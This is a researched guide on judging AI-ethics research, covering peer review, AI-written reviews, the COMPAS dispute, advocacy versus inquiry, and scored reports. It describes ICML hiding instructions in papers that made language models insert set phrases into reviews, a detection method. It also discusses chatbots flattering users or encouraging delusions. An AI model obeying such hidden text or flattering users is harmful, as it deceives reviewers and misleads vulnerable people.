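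An earlier NeurIPS experiment, in 2014, found 25.9% disagreement on 166 papers. *The Review Lottery*, a preprint by an independent researcher (Huang, 2026), used public scores for 36,113 papers to simulate pairs of committees at ICLR, another leading AI conference, from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend. Huang also tested the method against the NeurIPS experiment and reported that it underestimated disagreement, giving 21.9% compared with 26.6% when withdrawn papers are excluded. Openly reporting this shortfall makes the preprint easier to trust.

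### AI-written reviews and invented references

Since 2025, authors can't be sure that a person wrote the reviews they receive. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) classed 15,899 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-written, and more than half of all the reviews as involving some AI. Emi's company, Pangram, sells the detector and benefits from alarming figures. But when it ran the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was released, it classed none as entirely AI-written.

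In 2026, the organisers of another large conference, ICML, tried to enforce a ban on using language models in reviewing. One of their two rules for reviewers forbade any use of the models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews, but not for judging the work. In papers covered by the ban, the organisers hid instructions that told a language model to put two randomly chosen phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method caught 795 reviews by 506 people, all of whom had agreed not to use AI. The organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of them.

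The trick mainly catches careless reviewers who upload the paper to a language model and paste in the output. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found signs of much wider use. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Pangram's detector classed only 52.2% of a sample of reviews written under the ban as human-written.

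Kim's team also tested the two rules by moving 1,686 randomly chosen papers from the permissive rule to the ban and comparing them with 15,191 that stayed. Reviewers accepted 27.0% of the first group and 26.5% of the second, and gave both groups almost identical scores. This shows that the choice of rule made little difference, but because so many people broke the ban, we can't conclude that AI use makes little difference too.

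Other evidence suggests it does matter. Emi found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that AI-aided reviews matched final decisions less closely than human reviews did, even for borderline papers. But reviewers who use AI may differ from other reviewers in other ways, so neither result proves that AI caused these differences.

Invented references are a simpler test of reviewers' care, since anyone can look a reference up. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1%, cited works that do not exist. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 such papers at three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference. In computing education, a field closer to social science,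 *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

These are small shares of all papers, but each of the affected papers got past reviewers and editors with a fault that takes a minute to find. Reviewers also miss subtler faults. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an error the experimenters had planted.

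Peer review varies widely as evidence of a paper's quality. It is strongest when readers can see the reviews, the reviewers clearly understood the method, and the authors changed something important in response. It is weak when readers know only that the paper was peer reviewed. An unreviewed report might be just as sound as a published one, but readers know less about it and have to do more of the checking that a good reviewer would have done.

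### Routes for people without an institution

Journals and conferences generally accept submissions from people without an affiliation. The two best-known conferences on AI ethics are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Both hide authors' names from reviewers, which helps unknown authors, although a reviewer who has seen the preprint will know whose work it is.

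Some conferences have rules that are awkward for newcomers. ICML, for example, requires the group behind each paper to nominate a qualified author to review other submissions. A group with no experienced author should read the exceptions to this rule before it starts writing. ICML also has a track for position papers, which received 743 submissions in 2026 and bars reviewers from any use of AI. Acceptance there is one way to meet arXiv's requirement that position papers pass peer review before they are posted.

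*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a free online journal that publishes its reviews, suits modest but careful technical studies because its reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the claims and give little weight to the importance of the result. Journals that promise acceptance within days for a fee are risky, since some charge for review that nobody carries out.

Workshops, usually one-day meetings attached to a conference, are easier to get into. Their reviewers often read short papers quickly and accept work in progress. A workshop paper is a good way to meet people who know the subject. However, "accepted at NeurIPS" and "accepted at a NeurIPS workshop" are very different claims, and authors sometimes blur them.

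Other services review preprints directly. On PREreview, anyone with an ORCID can publish a review of a preprint, and authors can request one, though nobody has to respond. The reviews get DOIs, but a DOI is not evidence that a review or a paper is good. A friend of the authors can write a review, so readers need to look up the reviewer. Peer Community In works more like a journal. An editor who finds a preprint interesting recruits at least two reviewers and, if the paper passes, publishes a recommendation along with the reviews. Its communities mostly cover the life sciences, but its Registered Reports section accepts work from many fields and reviews the study plan before the authors collect data. A group planning to survey its own members could learn that its sample is unsuitable in time to change it.

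The Unjournal, a non-profit, pays experts several hundred dollars each to evaluate research, mostly in economics, social science and policy. It publishes their reports and numerical ratings with the authors' reply, but doesn't accept or reject papers. Authors can suggest their own work, but the organisation chooses what to evaluate.

A group can also recruit its own critic, ideally someone who knows the method and disagrees with the conclusion. A group that mentions its critic should say what it asked for and what it changed in response, and should publish the full criticism if the critic agrees. Thanking a famous researcher "for comments" doesn't show that the researcher agreed with the report.

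ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to examine a published paper, plus bonuses for the errors they find. It picks influential papers whose authors agree to take part, so few papers by volunteer groups will qualify, but these groups can copy the idea on a smaller scale. They might offer $20 for each reference that doesn't support its sentence and $300 for a mistake that changes a headline figure, and ask an outsider to settle disputes.

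AI review tools cost less still. In August 2026 the American Economic Association announced an arrangement to use one, Refine. Rousseau (2026) reports in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements* that the association's journals will run it only on papers for which editors have requested a revision or are seriously considering requesting one. Refine looks for technical mistakes and is not used to judge a paper's importance. Authors receive its comments and decide which to act on. Rousseau reports that authors in a pilot overwhelmingly supported this use.

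A volunteer group could reasonably copy this arrangement by running such a tool before publishing and having a person judge what it finds. Notes published by Princeton (2025) on a talk by Refine's co-founder, Ben Golub, recommend asking for no more than ten comments and report that the tool often could not read tables and figures properly. The notes also quote praise from two economists, but testimonials don't show how many errors the tool misses.

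AI tools are less reliable when they give an overall verdict. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) had three models review 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, split equally among rejected papers, posters and talks. The models' scores separated accepted from rejected papers but did not match the finer distinctions people made. A group should therefore use a tool to find specific errors, but not publicize the score it gives.

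The costs and times below are rough, and vary from one venue to another.

| Route | Cost to authors | Time | What it checks | How a reader can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Nothing to several thousand dollars | Several months to over a year | Argument, methods, novelty | Find the article on the journal's own site and look up the journal |
| AI ethics conference | Often several hundred dollars in fees, plus travel | Three to six months | Argument, methods, importance | Find the paper in the proceedings |
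| Workshop | Usually the registration fee | One to two months | Relevance and basic soundness | Check the workshop's list of papers |
| PREreview | Free | Days, or never | Whatever the reviewer chooses | Read the review and look up its author |
| Peer Community In | Free | Several months | Methods and conclusions | Read the recommendation and reviews |
| The Unjournal | Free | Several months | Evidence and usefulness | Read the evaluations and ratings |
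| Invited critic | Free, or a fee | Weeks | Whatever the critic knows best | Ask the critic |
| Paid error-finding | Tens to thousands of dollars | Weeks | Data, code, sums and references | Look for a public list of errors and payments |
| AI review tool | Free to a moderate fee | Minutes to hours | Consistency, mathematics, clarity | Ask for the full output, the date and the tool's name |
| Forum post | Free | Hours to days | Whatever readers notice | Read the comments |

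### Forums and AI-written text

Much independent writing on AI gets its first informed readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A good post can attract detailed objections from specialists within a day. Readers also vote on posts, but votes partly reflect whether people liked the conclusion, so a highly rated post with no substantive comments has had little review.

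Both sites now regulate AI-written text, in different ways. LessWrong requires authors to put it in labelled blocks that name the model. The rule includes AI text that a person has edited and human text that a model has substantially rewritten. It doesn't cover light AI editing, or facts and arguments that an author found with AI help and put in their own words. The site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on an AI detector. New users have little to gain from the labelled blocks, because moderators are unlikely to approve a first post that is mostly AI text.

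The moderators argue that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. An author should be able to explain why they are so sure of a claim, and may not be able to if a model chose the words. Several users who dictate their drafts and have a model tidy them objected that the rule would make good posts look like junk. The moderators replied that light clean-up of dictated text was fine. The part of an earlier LessWrong policy that covers AI agents is still in force. In nearly all cases, an agent may post only with a human partner who puts real work into the text and vouches for it.

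The EA Forum (2026) first asked authors to disclose their AI use. This failed because people who had hardly used AI wrote needless disclaimers, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it heavily. Since July 2026 the site has run each post through Pangram's detector and labelled those with high enough scores as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Authors can see the label before publishing and can ask the moderators to change it.

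Detectors can mislabel honest writers' work. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often classified human writing as AI-written when AI had only polished it. This could happen to a volunteer who writes in a second language and uses a chatbot to correct the grammar. Neither forum's rule covers whether a post is true, so an unlabeled post in the author's own words can still be nonsense.

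### Guidelines for preprints in AI ethics

*Preprinting in AI Ethics*, an article in Communications of the ACM by a journal editor, proposes seven guidelines for deciding whether to post a preprint and what to do afterwards. They are one person's suggestions for debate, and no repository enforces them, but they fit grassroots work well.

1. Consider another format. An essay that doesn't aim to be research belongs in a blog or magazine.
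2. Consider whether speed matters, either because people need the result now or because the authors need to show that they had it first.
3. Consider whether the work needs wide review. If it does, say so in the preprint and ask particular people for comments.
4. Think about how others could use or misuse an unreviewed finding, including to feed hype or to discourage a useful technology.
5. Follow academic standards of research ethics where possible, even if nobody requires it.
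6. Answer readers, revise the work, and if someone finds a grave error, correct it or take the preprint down.
7. Consider your own standing. Well-known authors can use their reputation to avoid criticism, and can hurt others by doing so.

The third guideline matters most to an unknown group, because posting a preprint doesn't bring the group readers. According to the article, the vast majority of preprints probably get no meaningful vetting, and preprints may favour people who are already powerful. Without a journal's name to go by, readers rely on the author's name, and they usually don't recognise a volunteer group's.

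The fourth guideline is hard to apply because withholding a weak finding about a dangerous product can also do harm. The article acknowledges that policymakers sometimes have to choose between uncertain knowledge and none. It is often better to publish the finding and state clearly beside it what the evidence can't show.

### COMPAS: a dispute that worked

Critics can catch problems after publication that reviewers didn't, if they can get the data. The best-known case in AI ethics began in May 2016, when the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Julia Angwin and colleagues. It examined COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Judges in Broward County, Florida, could see the scores when deciding whom to release before trial.

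ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in 2013 and 2014, matched them with arrests over the next two years, and put the data and code online. Its main figures treat a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, since police may watch some groups more closely than others.

| In ProPublica's data | Black defendants | White defendants |
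|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share with a low score, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been marked as risky. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been marked as safe.

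Northpointe replied in July with *COMPAS Risk Scales*, in which William Dieterich and colleagues reanalysed ProPublica's data. They stressed the last row, which shows that roughly six in ten people with a medium or high score went on to reoffend in both groups, so such a score meant about the same thing for each. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone could download the data and check the calculation.

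Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, who did not work for Northpointe, reached a similar view in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). Using the same data, they found that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both races. Within each group, a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 70% of the time. They also objected that ProPublica had turned a ten-point scale into a yes-or-no prediction.

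So both sides had their sums right and disagreed about what fairness requires. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why they couldn't both be satisfied, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, FNR the false negative rate, and PPV the share of people with a medium or high score who reoffend. The people correctly marked as risky make up p(1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly marked as risky. Dividing by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

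FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a new program had a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% for both groups. With ProPublica's reoffending rates of 51.4% and 39.4%, the formula gives false positive rates of 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white ones. The gap comes entirely from the different reoffending rates. Unless the predictions are perfect, closing it would make either the PPV or the false negative rate unequal.

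Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores with many levels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a score means the same thing in both groups, the groups can't have equal average scores both among people who reoffend and among people who don't, unless the groups reoffend at equal rates or prediction is perfect. These proofs don't depend on ProPublica's data, but the public dispute over its figures showed why they mattered, and Chouldechova used the data to illustrate hers.

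Many researchers had used ProPublica's COMPAS data file, but hardly anyone had questioned how it was built. Three years after its release, Matias Barenstein found an error by plotting the defendants by the date of their COMPAS score. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), he explained that ProPublica had correctly kept people who didn't reoffend only if it could follow them for two full years, but had kept people who did reoffend even if they were scored too late for that. The file therefore contained over 40% too many reoffenders. Correcting the error lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

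This did not overturn ProPublica's central finding. A false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had selected those correctly. False negative rates hardly changed, because the surplus reoffenders had scores similar to those of the other reoffenders. The figures in the row Northpointe relied on did fall. If the surplus was spread evenly, about 54% of Black defendants and 50% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, instead of 63% and 59%. The two rates are still close, so Northpointe's argument that a score means the same for both groups also roughly holds, though the scores were wrong about individuals more often than either side had thought.

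ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score, even after it allowed for criminal history, later offences, age and sex. This claim has held up less well. Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker argued in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that the analysis made assumptions about age that didn't fit the data. When they accounted for age better, they found no clear sign that COMPAS depended on race except through age and criminal history. They had to infer this from the scores in ProPublica's file because Northpointe had never published the formula.

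## Telling inquiry from advocacy

In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica wanted to expose unfair treatment of Black defendants and Northpointe wanted to defend its product, but both published analyses that outsiders could check. A reader therefore can't dismiss a report just because its authors have an agenda.

Advocacy is work meant to win support for a conclusion its authors already hold. A campaign leaflet can be accurate, and nobody expects it to present the other side. But a group that presents advocacy as research misleads readers, because they assume it would have reported whatever it found.

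Many respected AI researchers campaign, and this does not make their technical papers unreliable. According to Belfield, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. In 2018, 50 people boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, over one of its centres' links with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. Belfield discloses in a footnote that he is an associate fellow of a research centre he lists among the movement's achievements.

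### Reasoning backwards

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the habit of checking where a method will lead before agreeing to use it "sham reasoning". In such cases, he wrote, "it is the conclusion which determines what the reasoning shall be". The passage appears in the Lyceum Institute's *C.S. Peirce on “Sham Reasoning”* (2024). Peirce expected people who reason this way to come to treat argument as decoration.

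He blamed the habit of reasoning backwards on mixing inquiry with questions of conduct. If he was right, all AI ethics research is suspect, since conduct is its subject. But people can also reason backwards when no moral question is involved, as when an engineer keeps changing a benchmark until the company's model wins.

Susan Haack, a philosopher who took up Peirce's idea, distinguished two kinds of bad reasoner by their motives (Partisan Review, 1997). Sham reasoners argue for something they will never give up, while fake reasoners don't care whether a claim is true and argue for it to advance themselves. A campaigner is a sham reasoner if no evidence could persuade them that chatbots don't suffer. Someone who posts a grand theory of machine morality to gain followers is a fake reasoner. Genuine inquirers want the answer whatever it is, so they have a reason to look for contrary evidence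 and to admit where their own is weak. Haack (1995) complained that advocacy "research" had become so common that people were losing their grip on the ideas of truth and reason.

Readers can't see motives, however, and a bad motive wouldn't prove a report wrong. Haack conceded that sham reasoners sometimes reach the truth with good evidence, because commitment to a cause makes people work hard. The philosopher Jane Heal argued that the ideal of disinterested inquiry is hollow. In *The Erosion of Academic Virtue*, Haack (2023) agrees that intellectual virtues can serve bad ends but denies that Heal's conclusion follows.

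Haack's more useful reply is that inquiry can succeed even though individual inquirers are biased. In Partisan Review (1995), she argued that competition between supporters of rival theories is one way bias comes to light. She also warned against what she called the "passes for" fallacy, the mistake of concluding that all knowledge is prejudice because prejudice has sometimes passed for knowledge. An activist needs some standard of evidence to show that a company's study is slanted.

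### A study that could disappoint its authors

Anderson (2004) argues in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* that values may guide research as long as they don't "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". Readers can apply this test without knowing the researchers' motives, by checking whether the study's methods could have produced a result the researchers didn't want.

Her example is a 1997 book on divorce by a team of feminist researchers, including the psychologist Abigail Stewart. Other researchers, who regarded the traditional family as the ideal, had compared divorced families with married ones and looked for damage. Stewart's team objected that this is like judging hospitals by comparing the health of people inside and outside them, since marriages that end in divorce were already in trouble. The team asked instead how people's experiences of divorce differed and how they changed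 over time. It treated divorce as both a loss and a possible opportunity, so it could find evidence of either.

The team found its families through court records. Judith Wallerstein, a clinical psychologist who argued that divorce scars children for life, had studied people who came to a clinic, who were more likely than others to be coping badly. Anderson objects to this sample rather than to Wallerstein's gloomy view of divorce, because a fair sample could have tested that view.

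Stewart's team then got a result it disliked, that some children seemed to suffer when their fathers visited regularly. After further analysis, the team concluded that the harm arose where the parents were still fighting, and it recommended more spontaneous visits in those families. The researchers realised that they should examine results they liked just as hard. They rechecked their finding that divorced mothers were better adjusted if they worked full-time, and found that it held only for mothers who had worked before the divorce. Those who had been at home did worse if they took a job. Anderson draws a symmetry rule from this, that researchers should check welcome and unwelcome findings with the same rigour.

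The rule of digging into every result, welcome or not, raises the chance of false alarms. If researchers test ten subgroups with no real effect at the usual 5% level, they have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Readers should treat a finding from such digging as a lead until someone has tested it on new data.

A study can also test its hypothesis fairly and still give a one-sided view of a debate. Suppose a group that opposes companion chatbots studies only what harm they do. The study passes Anderson's test because it might find none, but its method could never reveal a benefit. Anderson considers such one-sided research less fruitful but still legitimate if its users remember its limits. The group's report could show that certain harms occur, but not that they outweigh the benefits.

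Mills (2006), in *Commentary on Elizabeth Anderson's "Uses of Value Judgments in Science"*, points out that Anderson's claim that values can improve research is bolder than the claims of many earlier feminist philosophers. A reader who rejects it can still use Anderson's test.

### How much evidence is enough

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Heather Douglas distinguishes two roles values can play in research. In a direct role, a value is the reason for a choice. This is legitimate when researchers choose a topic or refuse to run a cruel experiment, but not when they decide what the evidence shows. In an indirect role, values help decide how much evidence is enough, given the harm a mistake would do. Douglas considers this legitimate throughout a study.

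Suppose a volunteer group suspects that a chatbot encourages self-harm, and thinks that missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the group should consider a warning worthwhile when 9p is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 10%. The company may consider the two mistakes equally bad and want p above 50%. Both could accept a p of 30% and disagree about the warning without misreporting anything. But it would be misreporting for the group to call 30% proof of danger or for the company to call it proof of safety.

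Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should just report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Douglas answers that judgement enters before anyone can calculate a probability. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone had to decide how to count the doubtful slides, just as someone has to decide which doubtful chatbot replies count as harmful.

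Matthew Brown (2013) objected that philosophers in this debate automatically rank evidence above values, although evidence can be faulty too. That is a good reason to recheck a surprising result, but a group that lets its values overrule results has no protection against wishful thinking. The best protection is to write down the threshold before seeing the data and to apply it whatever the results are.

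### Critics who don't share the assumptions

Helen Longino attributes objectivity to communities rather than individual researchers, because people who share an assumption seldom notice it. She lists four conditions for effective criticism. Work must be open to criticism in public venues, the community must change its views in response, critics and authors must share some standards, and no one's opinion may count for more merely because they have power.

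Even an honest group will struggle to meet these conditions if its members all met on a server for people who believe chatbots are conscious. A company that shows a study only to its own staff will also struggle to meet them.

Haack (1993) insisted that science needs ways, even imperfect ones, of excluding cranks and long-discredited ideas. Equality among critics might seem to let them in, along with lobbyists who want an argument never to end. Longino can reply that her conditions bind critics as well. A critic who repeats an objection without dealing with the answer has stopped taking part, and the community may move on. A small group has a harder problem, because it can't supply its own opponents and has to invite them.

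### What affected people can see

Grassroots groups often say that affected people see what others miss. Philosophers call the academic version of this claim standpoint theory, and Stewart's divorce study gives it some support. Other researchers had found that women were financially worse off after divorce. Many women in Stewart's study agreed that their incomes had fallen but were pleased with the change because they now controlled the money, which income figures alone would not have shown.

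Anderson concludes that people have privileged but fallible authority over what is good for them. She also argues that emotions can be evidence about values. For example, someone who expects to love a political career and then finds it miserable has learned something about whether it is worthwhile for them. In *Getting to the Point*, Clough treats this argument as a key part of Anderson's paper.

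Haack was embarrassed by the suggestion that women have special insight into knowledge, and objected to the assumption that all women, or all Black people, think alike. The more careful standpoint theorists, such as Sandra Harding and Alison Wylie, don't assume this. They hold that people gain such insight by reflecting on their position, often together, not automatically by belonging to a group.

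Even then, people have more authority on what happened to them than on what anyone should do about it. A woman whose companion chatbot was shut down knows that she grieved, but she can't tell from her grief whether most users would be better off without one, or whether the chatbot had any feelings about being shut down. Another user may be equally sure that losing the chatbot was a relief. A report that quotes only one of them is one-sided, even if the researchers properly consulted the community.

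### Who paid

Universities and companies have interests too. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, is the best-known study of these interests in the field. It compares large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. The Abdallas searched the CVs of 135 computer scientists working on AI at four leading North American universities and could determine the funding of 83. Of these, 48 (58%) had received money from a large technology company. The share was also 58% among 33 who worked on AI ethics, and it rose to 97% when the Abdallas also counted ties such as past jobs and internships.

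The first figure is uncertain because the funding of 52 computer scientists is unknown. The share would be 36% if none of them had company money and 74% if all of them did. The tobacco comparison is a good reason to look for influence, but the ties found in CVs don't show that anyone's conclusions changed.

Later studies suggest that such ties have grown and often go undisclosed. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues examined 78,187 papers on language technology and found that industry's presence among the authors grew by 180% from 2017 to 2022. In the neighbouring field of social media research, Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues reported in 2026 that about half of the studies in top journals had industry ties that could have been disclosed, most of which went unmentioned.

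Medicine has the best evidence on whether funding affects results. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. A sponsor can get a favourable result from a well-run study by choosing a convenient question, such as whether its drug beats a weak rival. AI ethics seems to lack a comparable estimate, but companies in the field can choose convenient questions too.

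Independent groups can also have sponsors. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021) lists its supporters near the front, including Borealis AI, which belongs to the Royal Bank of Canada. Borealis's interim head wrote the opening remarks to the chapter on discrimination. The disclosure lets a reader check whether that chapter treats banks leniently. A group with no funding may still have a reputation or a cause to protect.

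### Six questions for a document

These arguments lead to six questions that a reader can answer mostly from the document itself. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) note in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* that philosophers have given up looking for a neat formal rule that separates good science from its imitators, so answering these questions takes judgement.

1. **Was the question open?** "How do companion chatbots affect lonely people?" is open. "How do companion chatbots exploit lonely people?" assumes part of the answer.
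2. **Could the method have given an unwelcome result?** Write down the result that the authors would have hated most, then find the step at which it would have appeared.
3. **Do the authors report contrary findings?** Look for null results, cases that didn't fit and answers that changed when the authors repeated the test. A long study with none of these is suspicious.
4. **Does the recommendation follow from the evidence?** Going from "this happens" to "ban it" requires further claims about costs, alternatives and what matters most. The authors should state and defend them.
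5. **Who paid, and who gains?** Include the authors' jobs, other organisations and public commitments.
6. **What happened when critics found errors?** Look for a dated correction, a reply or a new version. If nobody has criticised the work, the answer is unknown.

Librarians often use a checklist called AACODS, which Jess Tyndall of Flinders University published in 2010 for literature outside journals. The letters stand for authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. It is a good quick filter that prompts readers to check who wrote a report and when, whether it has a stated aim and method, what it leaves out and whether it adds anything.

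Its weakest part for judging grassroots work is authority, which rewards qualifications and links to a reputable organisation. An unaffiliated author with excellent data starts at a disadvantage, while a company's laboratory passes easily. Peirce saw the same problem in his own time. In the passage from the Lyceum Institute, he praised bodies that declare what science has settled, but said they deny "unofficial studies the weight which ought to be accorded to them".

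The objectivity item in AACODS also relies heavily on whether the author's standpoint is clear and the work seems balanced. But a campaigner can use a balanced tone, with a chatbot's help if needed, to describe a study that could only have had one result. Stewart's team was open about its feminism and would have looked biased to some readers, yet it published results it disliked. AACODS is most useful for deciding whether a report is worth reading closely, and the six questions are for use during that close reading.

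### Three documents scored

The three documents below come from people who want different things. The first, *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026), scores 31 jurisdictions (30 countries and the European Union) on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems have feelings. Rost writes as head of the Harder Problem Project. He also founded the campaign group SAPAN (the Sentient AI Protection and Advocacy Network), which ranks governments in its own Artificial Welfare Index.

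The second is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that in 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025) describes the December 2025 edition, which graded eight companies.

The third is Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), a company's study of its own chatbot.

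In the table, 2 means yes, 1 means partly and 0 means no. On the fifth question, 2 means the document discloses its funding and interests and nobody behind it gains from the result, while 1 means partial disclosure or a disclosed interest. Each cell gives a strict reader's score, then a generous reader's. Adding up scores across questions would be a mistake, because good disclosure doesn't make up for a method that could produce only one answer.

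| Question | Sentience Readiness Index | AI Safety Index | Anthropic's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the question open? | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Could the result have been unwelcome? | 0 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Are contrary findings reported? | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Does the recommendation follow? | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Who paid, and who gains? | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| What happened after criticism? | Unknown | 1 / 1 | 0 / unknown |

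In the Sentience Readiness Index, language models scored each country in six categories using Rost's published scoring guide, and people connected with his organisation reviewed the scores. The United Kingdom came first with 49 out of 100, and no country was rated above "partially prepared".

A strict reader will say that the choice of categories nearly guaranteed this result. In three of the six (institutional engagement, professional readiness and public discourse), countries score mostly for activity concerned with AI sentience. These three carry half the weight, and the average score in them is about 20. A country with 20 in each would need full marks in everything else to reach 60, where "moderately prepared" begins. Rost says that professional readiness measures "something that barely exists". A generous reader will accept these facts but answer that governments could have built what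 these categories measure, and that recording its absence is a finding.

Rost handles contrary evidence well. He reports that the Netherlands' score ranged from 30.4 to 50.3 when the scoring was repeated, and concedes that preparing for AI sentience could encourage people to believe in it too early. His recommendation that governments prepare now is weaker, because he argues that unnecessary preparation would cost little but doesn't estimate the cost.

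He declares that he had no funding and that he runs the organisation behind the index. The declaration doesn't mention SAPAN, which many readers would want to know about.

Because Rost published the category scores, anyone can check his sums, and some are wrong. The US scores give 0.2 × 35 + 0.15 × 45 + 0.15 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.15 × 50 = 43.5, but the paper reports 45.25. Sweden's scores give 33.0, but the paper reports 36.25. Rost attributes small gaps to rounding, but rounding each category to a whole number can't move the weighted average by more than half a point. He also says the United States stayed in the same tier every time, although its lowest score was 38.5 and the tier starts at 40. Most of the larger errors raise a country's score, which works against his claim that nobody is ready, so they look like ordinary mistakes rather than attempts to slant the results.

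Few grades in the AI Safety Index were above a C, according to Tech Brew, and every company got a D or an F for "existential safety". The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, concluded that no company had a plan for making superintelligence safe. The institute had also chosen the measures, collected the evidence and picked the outside experts who set the grades.

An A for existential safety would have been the most awkward result for the institute, because it would weaken the case for a prohibition. A strict reader will object that no company could have earned an A, since nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. A generous reader will reply that it is fair to ask for a plan, since several of these companies say they intend to build superintelligence. Grades in the other categories could vary more, and the index prints the better ones beside the Fs.

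The criticism of the companies follows from the grades. The index is nearly enough to justify calling on companies to publish safety plans, but justifying the institute's call for a prohibition also requires evidence about how likely a disaster is and what drawbacks a ban would have.

The institute has a possible conflict of interest because Elon Musk, an early donor, founded xAI, one of the companies graded. The panel gave xAI a D, so there is no sign that it favoured him. Companies could also answer a questionnaire before the panel graded them, which gave them some chance to correct the record.

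Anthropic used software to sort about 4.5 million conversations without staff reading them individually. It found that 2.9% were about emotional support, personal advice or similar needs, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Users' language tended to become slightly more positive as these conversations went on.

The question was open, and Anthropic could have found heavy use for companionship or a slide into despair. But the study measured the mood expressed in people's words within single conversations. Someone whose chatbot encourages a delusion may sound delighted by the end, and this method would count that as an improvement. The method also could not detect dependence that grows over months. Anthropic acknowledged that it had measured language and not lasting well-being, yet it described the lack of clear downward spirals as reassuring.

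It also reported that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations. Anthropic may deserve credit for publishing a figure that critics could use as evidence of flattery. But it mostly presented the figure as a sign that Claude resists only when safety requires it, and didn't test whether Claude should have disagreed more often.

It is obvious from the document that Anthropic paid for the study, owns the data and sells the product. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis because the conversations are private, so critics have little chance of finding an error. A strict reader scores this as a failure, while a generous one accepts that users' privacy comes first and leaves the score open until Anthropic lets independent researchers test the method under supervision.

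## Two cases followed from first post to outside use

The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, asked users for copies of their private conversations, which outsiders can't inspect at the companies. A Stanford-led team built a study largely on these logs. For his benchmark Spiral-Bench, Sam Paech had one AI play a suggestible user and another grade the replies, so he didn't need users' logs. Researchers at Princeton later rebuilt his test with human graders.

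### From a web form to a university study

In March 2025 a relative of Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old business coach in Quebec, came to believe that he had used ChatGPT to create a sentient, loving AI. The relative spent three weeks in a psychiatric hospital. Brisson found little help for families, so he began messaging people who had described similar experiences on Reddit and asked them to fill in an online form.

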